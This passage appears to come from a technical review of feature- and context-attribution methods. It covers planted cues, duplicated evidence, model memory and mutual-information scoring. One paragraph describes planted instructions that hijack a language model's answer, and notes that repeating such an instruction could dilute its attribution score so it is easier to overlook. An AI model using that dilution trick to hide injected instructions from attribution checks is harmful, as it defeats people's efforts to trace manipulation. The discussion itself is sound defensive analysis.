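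They then checked whether the original ranking stays valid, using 1,000 school arithmetic problems and Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. At each stage, they compared how well two rankings predicted which tokens would be deleted next. One ranking came from the full reasoning, and the other was recomputed at the start of the stage, when 10% more of the tokens were left than at the end. The recomputed ranking was consistently better, and the gap was widest at intermediate lengths. The recomputed ranking has a built-in advantage because the stage begins with it, but the original would have done equally well if the order of the scores had stayed the same.

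So the effect of removing a token does change in a modern language model as other tokens are deleted. It is harder to say whether it should have changed, because the likelihood covers the remaining reasoning as well as the answer. Deleting a token also removes its own contribution to that likelihood, so an unexpected token may look unnecessary only because it was unexpected.

The shortened reasoning remained useful. Pronouns were deleted early, but most equations and mathematical symbols were kept. A weaker model trained on the shortened reasoning did better than one trained on text that other methods had cut to the same length. Singh and Hakkani-Tür kept much more of the text than Feng and colleagues did, which may be the main reason their results differed.

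Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, repeated the shortening without computing scores. They shortened a worked example in a prompt for turning programming instructions into logical formulas, and kept a cut only if the output stayed the same on two test inputs and again on a second run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed 65% of the characters on average. The cuts tended to remove ordinary prose and leave labels and logical expressions. Large models can thus also do without most of an input, though the text that remains here looks more useful than "did".

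*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports how deleting single tokens from questions about cause and effect changes accuracy, with 100 runs for the full question and 100 for each deletion. Deleting tokens that a person would not need often changed accuracy a lot, and for one question with low accuracy, many different deletions each raised it to nearly 100%. The important tokens also varied widely between almost identical questions. We would expect this variation if second-order sensitivity were high, but the experiment never removes a second token after the first.

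Most current tests of attribution in language models still rank the parts of the input once, rather than again after each deletion. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks tokens this way, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) ranks whole sentences. The second paper's method won all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. Because the ranking was fixed, those wins don't depend on how the scores change after a deletion.

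## Inserting inputs whose effect is known

When a word's score rises sharply after a deletion, it may be unclear whether the network's use of that word changed. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by inserting something whose influence they control. For example, they insert a word during training that determines the label, or paste in an object that the network has learned not to rely on, and then check which parts of the input receive high scores.

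The inserted part should get a score that matches its influence, and the other scores should change only as much as the output requires. In a conserving method, the other scores change in total by the change in the output minus the inserted part's score (the redistribution identity). For example, if a network ignores the word "really", adding it to a review leaves the output unchanged, so a conserving method that gives "really" a score of 0.3 must lower the other words' scores by a total of 0.3.

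But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the inserted part should get a score of zero. The part may only be redundant, as "fun" is when "great" is already enough to produce the output. We can be sure that zero is the right score only if we know that the network ignores the inserted part whatever else is present.

### Spliced documents

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from many texts and joined them ten at a time. If a network assigns such a hybrid document to the electronics newsgroup, the word with the highest score for electronics should come from an electronics post. They discarded 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids because the predicted topic matched none of the ten sentences.

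This test needs no human annotators, who can mark different words from the ones the network uses. For example, the surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network could well use it to identify electronics posts. The annotator of one of those posts didn't mark it.

The table shows how often the top-scoring word came from the right topic. The GRU, like the LSTM, processes a text word by word, while the CNN processes short windows of words. LIMSSE, the paper's own variant of LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on short stretches of the text.

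| Method | GRU | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Size of the gradient | 45% | 25% | 79% |
| Gradient times input | 79% | 59% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% | 60% | 89% |
| Removal effect | 78% | 54% | 82% |
| LRP | 82% | 79% | 89% |
| LIMSSE | 85% | 83% | 89% |

Removal effects scored only 54% on the LSTM, but 77% when Poerner and colleagues removed seven neighboring words at a time. This suggests that neighboring words were redundant. LIMSSE's lead also depends on the task. In a separate test on unedited sentences, a method succeeded if its top-scoring word was the subject that makes a verb singular or plural. For the GRU, LRP found the subject 90% of the time and LIMSSE 62%.

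The correct answers are only approximate, because a positive review can contain neutral or negative sentences. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the percentages. Their test also checks just one word per document. They did not compare a sentence's scores in the original post with those in the hybrid, so the results don't show whether the other scores changed as they should.

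### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a similar test for images, called BAM. They made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network did not need the objects. Its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when they were absent, and fell to 9.8%, about the level of guessing, when only the objects were left.

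A pasted object should therefore score lower in the scene network than in the object network. Within the scene network, it should also score lower than the patch of scenery it covers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer, were best at scoring the object lower than the scenery. Guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, tended to highlight the object in both networks.

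Yang and Kim also varied how many kinds of scene contained a dog during training. When only bamboo forests contained one, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene did, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog followed these differences closely, while the scores from the other heatmap methods changed much less.

Yang and Kim also ran a test that comes closer to redistribution, in which they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's outputs almost the same. Most methods, though not Grad-CAM or plain gradients, still gave that region a much higher score than before in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim count these increases as false alarms. Some probably are, but the dog also alters the scenery underneath it, so evidence from the dog may have replaced evidence from the scenery.

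The rest of the heatmap could help settle this. If a conserving method assigns more attribution to the dog's region and the output stays the same, the other regions must lose the same amount. But Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores and rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so the totals can't be recovered. The rescaling can even make the dog's region appear to gain when the only real change is a drop in the highest score elsewhere.

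### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in the training data of text classifiers. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of some of the original texts, inserting the made-up words at random positions and labelling each copy according to those words. In the simplest version, the label depends on a single made-up word. In harder versions, that word counts only if another special word is also present, or the label depends on the order of two made-up words.

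They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. On texts whose labels depended only on the markers, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the design as important because it establishes what the model relies on, which human highlights alone cannot do.

The table shows the results for BERT as precision, the share of the top-ranked words that are markers. Bastings and colleagues checked the top word when one marker decided the label, and the top two words when the label depended on the order of two markers.

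| Method | Short reviews, one marker | Short reviews, ordered pair | Long reviews, one marker | Long reviews, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
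| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The size of the gradient is best throughout, although it is never negative and doesn't add up to the output. But it barely beat random choice on the LSTM in the hybrid documents. On the LSTMs that Bastings and colleagues trained, its precision was about 0.5 for rules with two words, because it typically found only one of the two. Gradient times input did better there, with perfect precision for a single marker on all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the marker needed a second word. So a method's success with one rule or network doesn't reliably predict its success with another. Each result also comes from a single training run.

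Integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline. For one marker in long reviews, changing the baseline from mask symbols to padding lowered the method's precision from 0.99 to 0.28 with the same network and reviews.

Precision also doesn't measure how large the scores are or what happens to the scores of the other words. Bastings and colleagues ran a version in which the marker contradicted the original label. If a review full of praise is now classified as negative because of one marker, words like "wonderful" should no longer be credited with the classification. Checking their scores would be a good test of whether credit is redistributed, but Bastings and colleagues only measured where the markers ranked, and found much the same as before.

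### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces 50 artificial bird species. Each has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw a bird with any of these parts removed. Half of the training images are missing a random number of parts, so a bird without a beak is in-distribution for networks trained on them.

They compared 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. One of their measures is the rank correlation between the scores of the five parts and the effects of removing them, reported on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means no correlation. Converted to the usual scale of −1 to 1, the correlations on three standard networks were 0.18 to 0.34 for integrated gradients and only 0.02 to 0.10 for gradient times input. The best result was 0.58, for RISE, which estimates importance from many randomly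 masked copies of the image. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its predictions with similar training images, had a correlation of −0.52.

The same methods mostly did well at identifying which parts matter at all. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either the methods can't reliably measure the parts' relative importance or a heatmap is too simple to describe the network.

Redundancy may be part of the reason. The nine tails, six pairs of wings and four beaks allow 216 combinations for only 50 species, so these three parts alone usually identify the bird. Removing the eyes or feet may then change very little, so tiny differences would decide how the removal effects rank. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

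The birds would be ideal for testing redistribution. Each bird has five parts and therefore only 32 versions, so one could compute exact Shapley values on familiar images and compare them before and after removing the beak. Hesse and colleagues compute the scores only on the complete bird, as in an ordinary deletion test.

### The source tag on horse photographs

In the best-known example of this kind, the cue got into the data by accident. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) used LRP to examine an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, LRP assigned most of the relevance to a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

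The classifier missed the horse when the tag was edited out of the photograph, and reported a horse when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. A deep neural network gave practically the same prediction and heatmap for the same horse photograph with and without the tag. The two systems had almost equal average precision in recognizing horses (80.5% and 81.6%), so the ordinary benchmark had not revealed the problem.

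Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that when they removed the tag, its relevance vanished and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. If the totals were conserved, the tag's score must have equaled its removal effect, as in an additive model. This is one of the few direct observations in this literature of whether relevance is redistributed, but it comes from inspecting individual heatmaps, and the paper gives no totals.

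The experiment also used a Fisher vector classifier instead of a neural network. This older design summarizes local features and describes separate areas of the image with separate sets of numbers. Steady scores are less surprising here than in a deep network, where distant parts of the image can interact.

They later found that the deep network also used an accidental cue. It recognized some airplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make the photographs square, which for airplanes was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

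### Watermarks in 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question whether a highlighted watermark shows that a network relies on it. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third, on none.

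The networks learned the cue when it was useful. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network rated a random dog picture as more doglike than a random cat picture. For networks trained with the misleading watermark, this figure fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs in the test images. For networks trained on images where it was equally common on both, the figure stayed at about 89% on all three kinds of test image.

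They then scored every test image with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods. All five highlighted the watermark in all the networks, even those trained without watermarked images. Whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information from the network.

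This seriously weakens the heatmap as evidence of what a network has learned, but it doesn't overturn the conclusion about the horse classifier. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car changed the predictions, a result that doesn't depend on LRP.

Some of the importance given to the watermark may also be correct. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when one appeared mostly on dogs, falling from 90% to 85%, so the watermark affected their outputs. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may need the watermark's pixels to cancel it out and classify the animal underneath. Those pixels could have large positive and negative scores that sum to nearly zero. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, so these scores would look the same as strong reliance on the watermark.

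Clark and colleagues came closer than the earlier studies to testing redistribution in a neural network, because they recomputed the scores for both versions of each image. In their example of a dog, subtracting one heatmap from the other left the watermark as practically the only visible structure, so the scores in the untouched areas changed much less than those in the watermark. They did not compare these changes with the change in the network's output for each image, so it is still unknown whether the scores in the untouched areas changed by the right amount.

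A network trained with the misleading watermark can treat its absence as a sign of a cat. The attribution methods highlighted the watermark when it was present, but in images without it, they gave the area where it would have been only about average importance.

### Language models

A similar asymmetry appears in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026). The researchers scored the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, instead of words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many simpler components. For 100 pairs of sentences, the researchers either deleted the one word that carried sentiment or added a clause with sentiment to a neutral sentence.

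The test measured how often the features that changed got higher scores than those that didn't. They did 79% of the time for insertions but only 52% for deletions, close to the 50% that guessing would give. This is probably because a feature tied to a deleted word is no longer active, which leaves little to score. A heatmap recomputed after a deletion is therefore unlikely to show what is missing.

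The scores in this study explain a small classifier trained on the features, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured each feature's effect on the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". This is a weakness, because the classifier and the language model may use the features differently. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input also agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that the methods are right.

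Other recent work uses planted cues for related purposes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) traces shortcuts in text classifiers to particular attention heads and builds a detector from them, which it compares with integrated gradients and LIME. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains language models on invented facts that the models could have learned only from certain documents. It scores the training documents instead of the parts of an input. The evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text hid it. Researchers also insert duplicates of evidence that a prompt already contains. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) inserts information to check a model's statement of what it relied on.

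### An offset that changes nothing

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made a change to the input that provably has no effect on the output. They added the same offset m to every image and corrected for it inside the network. A neuron in the first layer computes wx + b, where b is a constant called the bias. If the new bias is b − wm, then

$$w(x + m) + (b - wm) = wx + b$$

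and everything after the first layer stays the same. They did this with a network that reads handwritten digits. In the original data, pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an offset of −1 made them run from −1 to 0.

Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. For example, in a one-pixel model with a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, a white pixel (value 1) produces an output of 2, and gradient times input gives it a score of 2. After the offset, the white pixel has the value 0 and the bias is 2. The output is still 2, but the pixel's score is now 0.

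Integrated gradients passed this test with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black also moved from 0 to −1. Kindermans and colleagues then used an offset that varied from pixel to pixel, designed to make a cat appear in the gradient times input heatmap of a digit. They limited the offset's strength so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution, which bases its reference point on how the data vary.

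Kindermans and colleagues argue that a method is unreliable if its scores respond to something that doesn't affect the prediction. This is open to dispute, because attribution scores of this kind measure a difference from a reference point, and the offset changes the meaning of zero from black to white. The two heatmaps therefore compare the input with different reference points, and both can be correct.

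The algebra supports this reply for integrated gradients. Adding the offset to both the baseline and the images changes neither the difference between them nor the gradients along the line that connects them. The scores therefore stay the same for any constant offset, including the cat image. The cat appeared in the scores because the baseline was still a uniform image, although black in the shifted data was no longer uniform.

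Kindermans and colleagues partly accept this. They note that normalizing the data to undo the offset would have prevented many of the methods from failing, but that it would not undo other changes to the input. They also worry about text and audio, where a bad reference point is harder to notice than in images.

The experiment shows that a heatmap is hard to interpret without its reference point, but not that the scores misdescribe the network. This also matters outside contrived examples. Clark and colleagues found that the methods gave watermarks much less importance when small numbers, rather than large ones, represented bright pixels, even though the choice of encoding is purely a convention.

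### Do planted cues make a network unusual?

The tests with pasted objects, planted words and removable bird parts rely on networks trained on altered or artificial data, and a method might behave differently on networks trained on ordinary data. But in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, planting markers lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so the networks look normal in this respect. The researchers also scattered some of the markers for the two-word rules through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the markers alone would not make a text unusual.

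But networks with equal accuracy can work differently, as the horse classifier and the deep network showed. A planted marker is also an unusually clean cue, because it has no other meaning and its rule has no exceptions, whereas only a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Real cues are usually mixed with other evidence, which makes it much less clear what the right scores would be.

The cue may also matter to one network and not to another. *SwordBench* (2026) put text watermarks on photographs and suggests that the image model DINOv2 doesn't learn to attend to such text, unlike CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images together with captions. A low attribution score for the watermark could therefore be right for DINOv2 and wrong for CLIP, so researchers must check whether each network uses the cue before judging the scores.

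A different concern with the birds is that training on incomplete ones may change what a network relies on. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures had little effect on their results, but they still recommend also testing on natural photographs.

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but that passing doesn't guarantee it will work on real images. This is reasonable within a single type of network, but a method that fails on one type may work on another. Gradient size was nearly useless for the LSTM on the hybrid documents, yet it found almost every planted marker for BERT.

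## Repeated evidence in the context of language models

Language models often answer questions using text supplied with the question, such as passages from a search engine or pages of an annual report. This text is the model's context, and context attribution scores each passage or sentence in it by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers who plant a cue usually make sure that nothing else in the input carries the same information, but real documents can repeat information. For example, an annual report may give the same profit in both a table and the summary, and either one may be enough for the answer.

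*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a passage that supports a statement from one that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it. Context attribution identifies causes, so a high score doesn't mean that a passage supports the answer.

### Two ways to score a passage

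The removal effect works for passages as it does for words. If R is the model's answer, Q the question and C the context, the score of passage sᵢ is

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i)$$

With hundreds of sentences in the context, the separate runs can take far more computation than writing the answer did. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation, sometimes by a factor of 300 or more, by reusing the computations for the text before each deletion and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Removal effects in a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those in a model with 70 billion.

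Their third shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This assumes a paragraph's removal effect is close to the sum of its sentences' removal effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the two had a correlation of 0.97. But this check compares each paragraph only with its own sentences, so it can't detect repetition between paragraphs. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one changes little, and the procedure may drop both before it scores any sentences. If it keeps only one, the sentence with the fact gets a high score, because sentences are scored in the shortened context, without the other paragraph.

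In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the removal effects with a number of runs that depends on the permitted error but not on the length of the text. Their guarantee requires the output to change smoothly as parts of the context are gradually suppressed. But better estimates don't help with copies, because the exact effect of removing each copy is close to zero.

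ContextCite deletes many sentences at once. In every run, it keeps each sentence with probability one half and records the log-odds of the original answer. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and uses its weights as the scores. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fit includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

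Copies of a fact don't add up like this. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise, as in the network where either word was enough. Without the penalty, the linear fit gives each copy a weight equal to the probability that all the other copies are missing. A single copy gets 1, two copies get 0.5 each and three get 0.25 each. These weights are the copies' Banzhaf values, which don't always add up to the output. They total 1 for two copies but 0.75 for three and 0.5 for four, and the penalty lowers the total further. ContextCite can still detect a repeated fact that removal effects miss, because when there are two copies, a quarter of its runs remove both.

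### How often documents repeat a fact

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks built on long documents with charts and tables. For one question, the model has to find the largest percentage of voters who thought that a campaign had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence for the answer, 92%. The text on that page also gives the figure, and so do another chart and a sentence on page 34.

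In the main sample from the first benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In the second, 28% had an unmarked passage or image that was enough on its own to establish a required fact. Copies were most common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) and rare in tutorial slides (1 of 24). The AI model Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently rechecked 60 of them. They found that Claude's errors were mostly missed copies rather than false ones, and correcting for this raises both rates to about a third.

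Benchmarks that accept only the marked evidence therefore misjudge some systems. A search tool that returns page 34 for the mudslinging question is scored as a failure. On the 46 questions with a copy on another page, accepting copies raised the success rate of four search tools by 13 to 24 percentage points. For citations, accepting copies reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems. One model rose from 20th place to 4th because it tended to cite a single sufficient passage, while the original scoring rewarded systems for citing every copy.

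### Masking one copy or all of them

To test how copies affect attribution, Yuan and colleagues covered parts of the pages with grey boxes and asked the questions again. They used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls with no known copy. Each input had six pages, including the copy if one was known. Such inputs are common in practice, since a standard search returned both the marked page and a copy in its top five results for half of the questions about copied facts.

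Three of the models read images of the pages, and Qwen3-4B read the text. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing masked. The last column gives the result of a validity check.

| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Survived masking the marked evidence | Survived masking every known copy | Survived the first mask but not the second | Controls that survived |
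|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 14.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11.6% |

For 41 to 56% of the correct answers, the marked evidence looked unimportant when it was masked, but the answer failed once every known copy was removed. Random masks of the same area changed only 4 to 10% of answers.

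The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 23 to 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 38 to 76% for Qwen3-4B. Yuan and colleagues also chose the facts for this experiment instead of sampling them at random. When they kept only the inputs from their main sample, the results were similar, at 40 to 55%, but this left just 10 to 14 correct answers per model.

Two of the four models failed the validity check, which used control questions that a model couldn't answer without the document. No more than 20% of those answers were supposed to survive masking the marked evidence. InternVL3 narrowly exceeded this limit and GPT-6.1 Sol clearly did, so the masking is not validated for these two models under the rule Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. The researchers then read the surviving controls and found that the fact was still somewhere on the pages, for instance in a picture, in 8 of 11 cases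 for InternVL3 and 14 of 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Without those cases, the survival rates fall to 6.5% and 9.4%.

I don't think the failed check undermines the main finding. An answer that relies on an overlooked copy stays the same under both masks, so overlooked copies make the effect look smaller than it is. The two models that passed the check also showed the largest effects.

Some current tools rely on the kind of test that failed here. EVICT masks the region a model cites, and if the answer doesn't change, EVICT withholds it. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had always cited the marked evidence, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers when a copy was present, compared with 16% on the controls. DocAttriBench, a benchmark that uses masking to decide which region is the correct evidence, kept 68% of the questions without a copy but only 37% of those with one. It therefore underrepresents the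 questions on which masking is least reliable.

### Necessity, dependence and source

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that one could ask about the chart on page 7:

- Is this region necessary? Mask the chart and see whether the answer changes.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Mask every place that gives the figure of 92%.
- Which copy did the model read? No combination of masks can settle this.

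If the model still answers 92% without the chart, the chart was unnecessary, and a removal effect of zero is correct. But that zero doesn't mean the answer was independent of the document. Masking every copy shows that the answer did depend on it, but not which copy the model used, because the result would be the same whether the model used page 7, page 34 or both.

Changing the figure on one page and seeing which version the model repeats might not show how the model used the two pages when they agreed, because the pages would then contradict each other.

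ContextCite's scores behave roughly as expected from the imaginary model. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen3-4B with 128 random deletions per question. The marked evidence scored an average of 10.1 when a copy was present, about a third of its 32.8 average in the controls. All the copies together scored 30.6, close to the control average. The average rank of the best-placed block of marked text fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a reader who checks only the first few sources could miss it.

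These averages cover only 24 questions with copies and 44 controls, and Yuan and colleagues did not adjust the scores for answer length. The scores were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.46 between those from 64 deletions and those from 128. More importantly, the comparison is between different questions. A direct test of redistribution would delete the copy on page 34, run ContextCite again on the same question and check whether page 7's score rises to the full amount.

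### The model's memory as another copy

A model may also know a fact from its training. Its memory then acts as one more copy, and no mask can cover it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models' answers came from memory or from the retrieved passages. They took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A new answer with the false number must have come from the passages, and one with the original number must have come from memory. In six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to at least 89% of those answers.

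They then tested whether attribution scores could identify the remembered answers without editing. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a score correctly orders a randomly chosen remembered answer and a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. Removal effects reached only 0.541 to 0.667, and the highest figure comes from the smallest model, which had just six remembered answers. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.507, no better than guessing.

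Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage tests something different from editing it. Deletion takes support away from every possible answer at once, whereas editing makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the model must rely on one or the other. If other passages or the model's memory also supply the number, deleting one passage has little effect, whichever source the model used.

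The best signal compared the model's certainty about the disputed number with and without the passages, and its average AUROC was 0.79. Even this signal mostly measures the model's existing knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the edited text in 191 of them.

The labels are imperfect because a model may use a passage and still not follow an implausible edit to it. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers counted as remembered, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The weak results for deletion therefore partly reflect flaws in the labels.

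In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) changed the memory of three models directly by training them further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They compared the attribution scores before and after this training. Each question came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had not seen. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

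The rankings changed a lot. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some methods kept almost none of their original order. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer tended to fall after the training. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal activations, changed only slightly overall. No method distinguished the familiar passages from the new ones much better than guessing, as the best was right 52% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

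Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to measure support. But if they measure the effect of removing a passage, they should fall once the model can answer without it, just as the score of "great" should change when "fun" is added. Some of the change may also be noise, given how much ContextCite's scores varied with the number of deletions in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

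The passages were also highly redundant. For Qwen3-32B before the extra training, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover all of the accuracy gained from the context. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, so the other three must have contained much of the same information.

### Three ways to score a duplicate

When a context contains a passage and an exact copy of it, an attribution method can split the credit between them, give both zero, or credit only one. The table applies these policies to the imaginary model that needs at least one copy. Under each policy, a passage that appears only once has a score of 1.

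| Policy | Scores of the passage and its copy | Rise in the remaining score when one of them is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Split the credit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give both zero | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Credit one | 1 and 0 | 0 or 1, depending on which one is deleted |

Shapley values split the credit between copies of a fact, and ContextCite does so approximately. The scores of two copies add up to the importance of the fact, but each copy looks weaker than it would alone. This could matter for security. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. An attacker who repeated the instruction four times might reduce each copy's score to an eighth, making the instruction easier to overlook.

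Both copies have a removal effect of zero. This is correct in that neither copy is necessary on its own, but using these scores to shorten a context is dangerous. A developer who deletes every passage with a score of zero would delete both copies and lose the answer. Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids this.

Crediting only one copy works well for shortening a context, since it identifies which passage to keep and which to discard. However, the choice between identical passages is arbitrary, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding about which one the model used. Crediting one copy also violates balanced contributions, because deleting the credited copy raises the other's score by 1, while deleting the uncredited copy leaves the credited copy's score unchanged.

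### Conditioning on the rest of the context

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that a passage should get credit only for what the rest of the context doesn't already provide. They point out that a safety instruction usually has no more effect after five repetitions than after one, so repetition shouldn't increase its importance. Crediting every copy can also give the false impression that several independent sources agreed.

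Their method, RISE, is based on conditional mutual information. This measures how much a passage Cᵢ reduces the uncertainty about the output T for someone who already knows all the other passages:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}), \qquad \text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The information is an average over many possible contexts, so estimating it requires a collection of prompts.

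One corollary in the paper is that exact duplicates both get a score of zero, because each provides the same information as the other. Sengupta and colleagues also claim, without proof, that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. Any passage with a nonzero score is a counterexample, because adding an exact copy of it reduces its score to zero.

Suppose the output is yes or no with equal probability, and passage A determines which. When A is alone in the context, it provides 1 bit of information and has a RISE score of 1. If we add an exact copy of A, the copy is redundant, so A should keep its score of 1 according to the claim, but the corollary implies that its score falls to 0.

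The scores of unrelated passages can also change. Suppose the output consists of two independent yes-or-no answers, one determined by passage A and the other by passage B. Each passage has a score of 0.5. Adding a copy of A lowers A's score to 0 and raises B's to 1, although neither the output nor B's part in it has changed.

The rules of mutual information show exactly when the claim fails. If C′ is redundant given the original context, then

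$$I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}, C') = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) - I(C'; T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

The last term is the information that the added passage would provide if Cᵢ were missing. If the added passage is an exact copy of Cᵢ, this is all the information Cᵢ provided, so nothing is left of Cᵢ's score. The scores are certain to stay the same only if the term is zero for every original passage, as it is when the added passage is irrelevant. The claim is therefore true of irrelevant text but not of repeated text, which RISE is meant to handle.

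Other parts of the paper favor crediting one copy. In one example, two people tell someone to turn left to reach a café, a third says to turn right, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues would credit the first speaker and give the second almost nothing for repeating the advice. But the formula doesn't account for who spoke first. The first speaker's advice also adds nothing when the second speaker's is already included, so both get zero.

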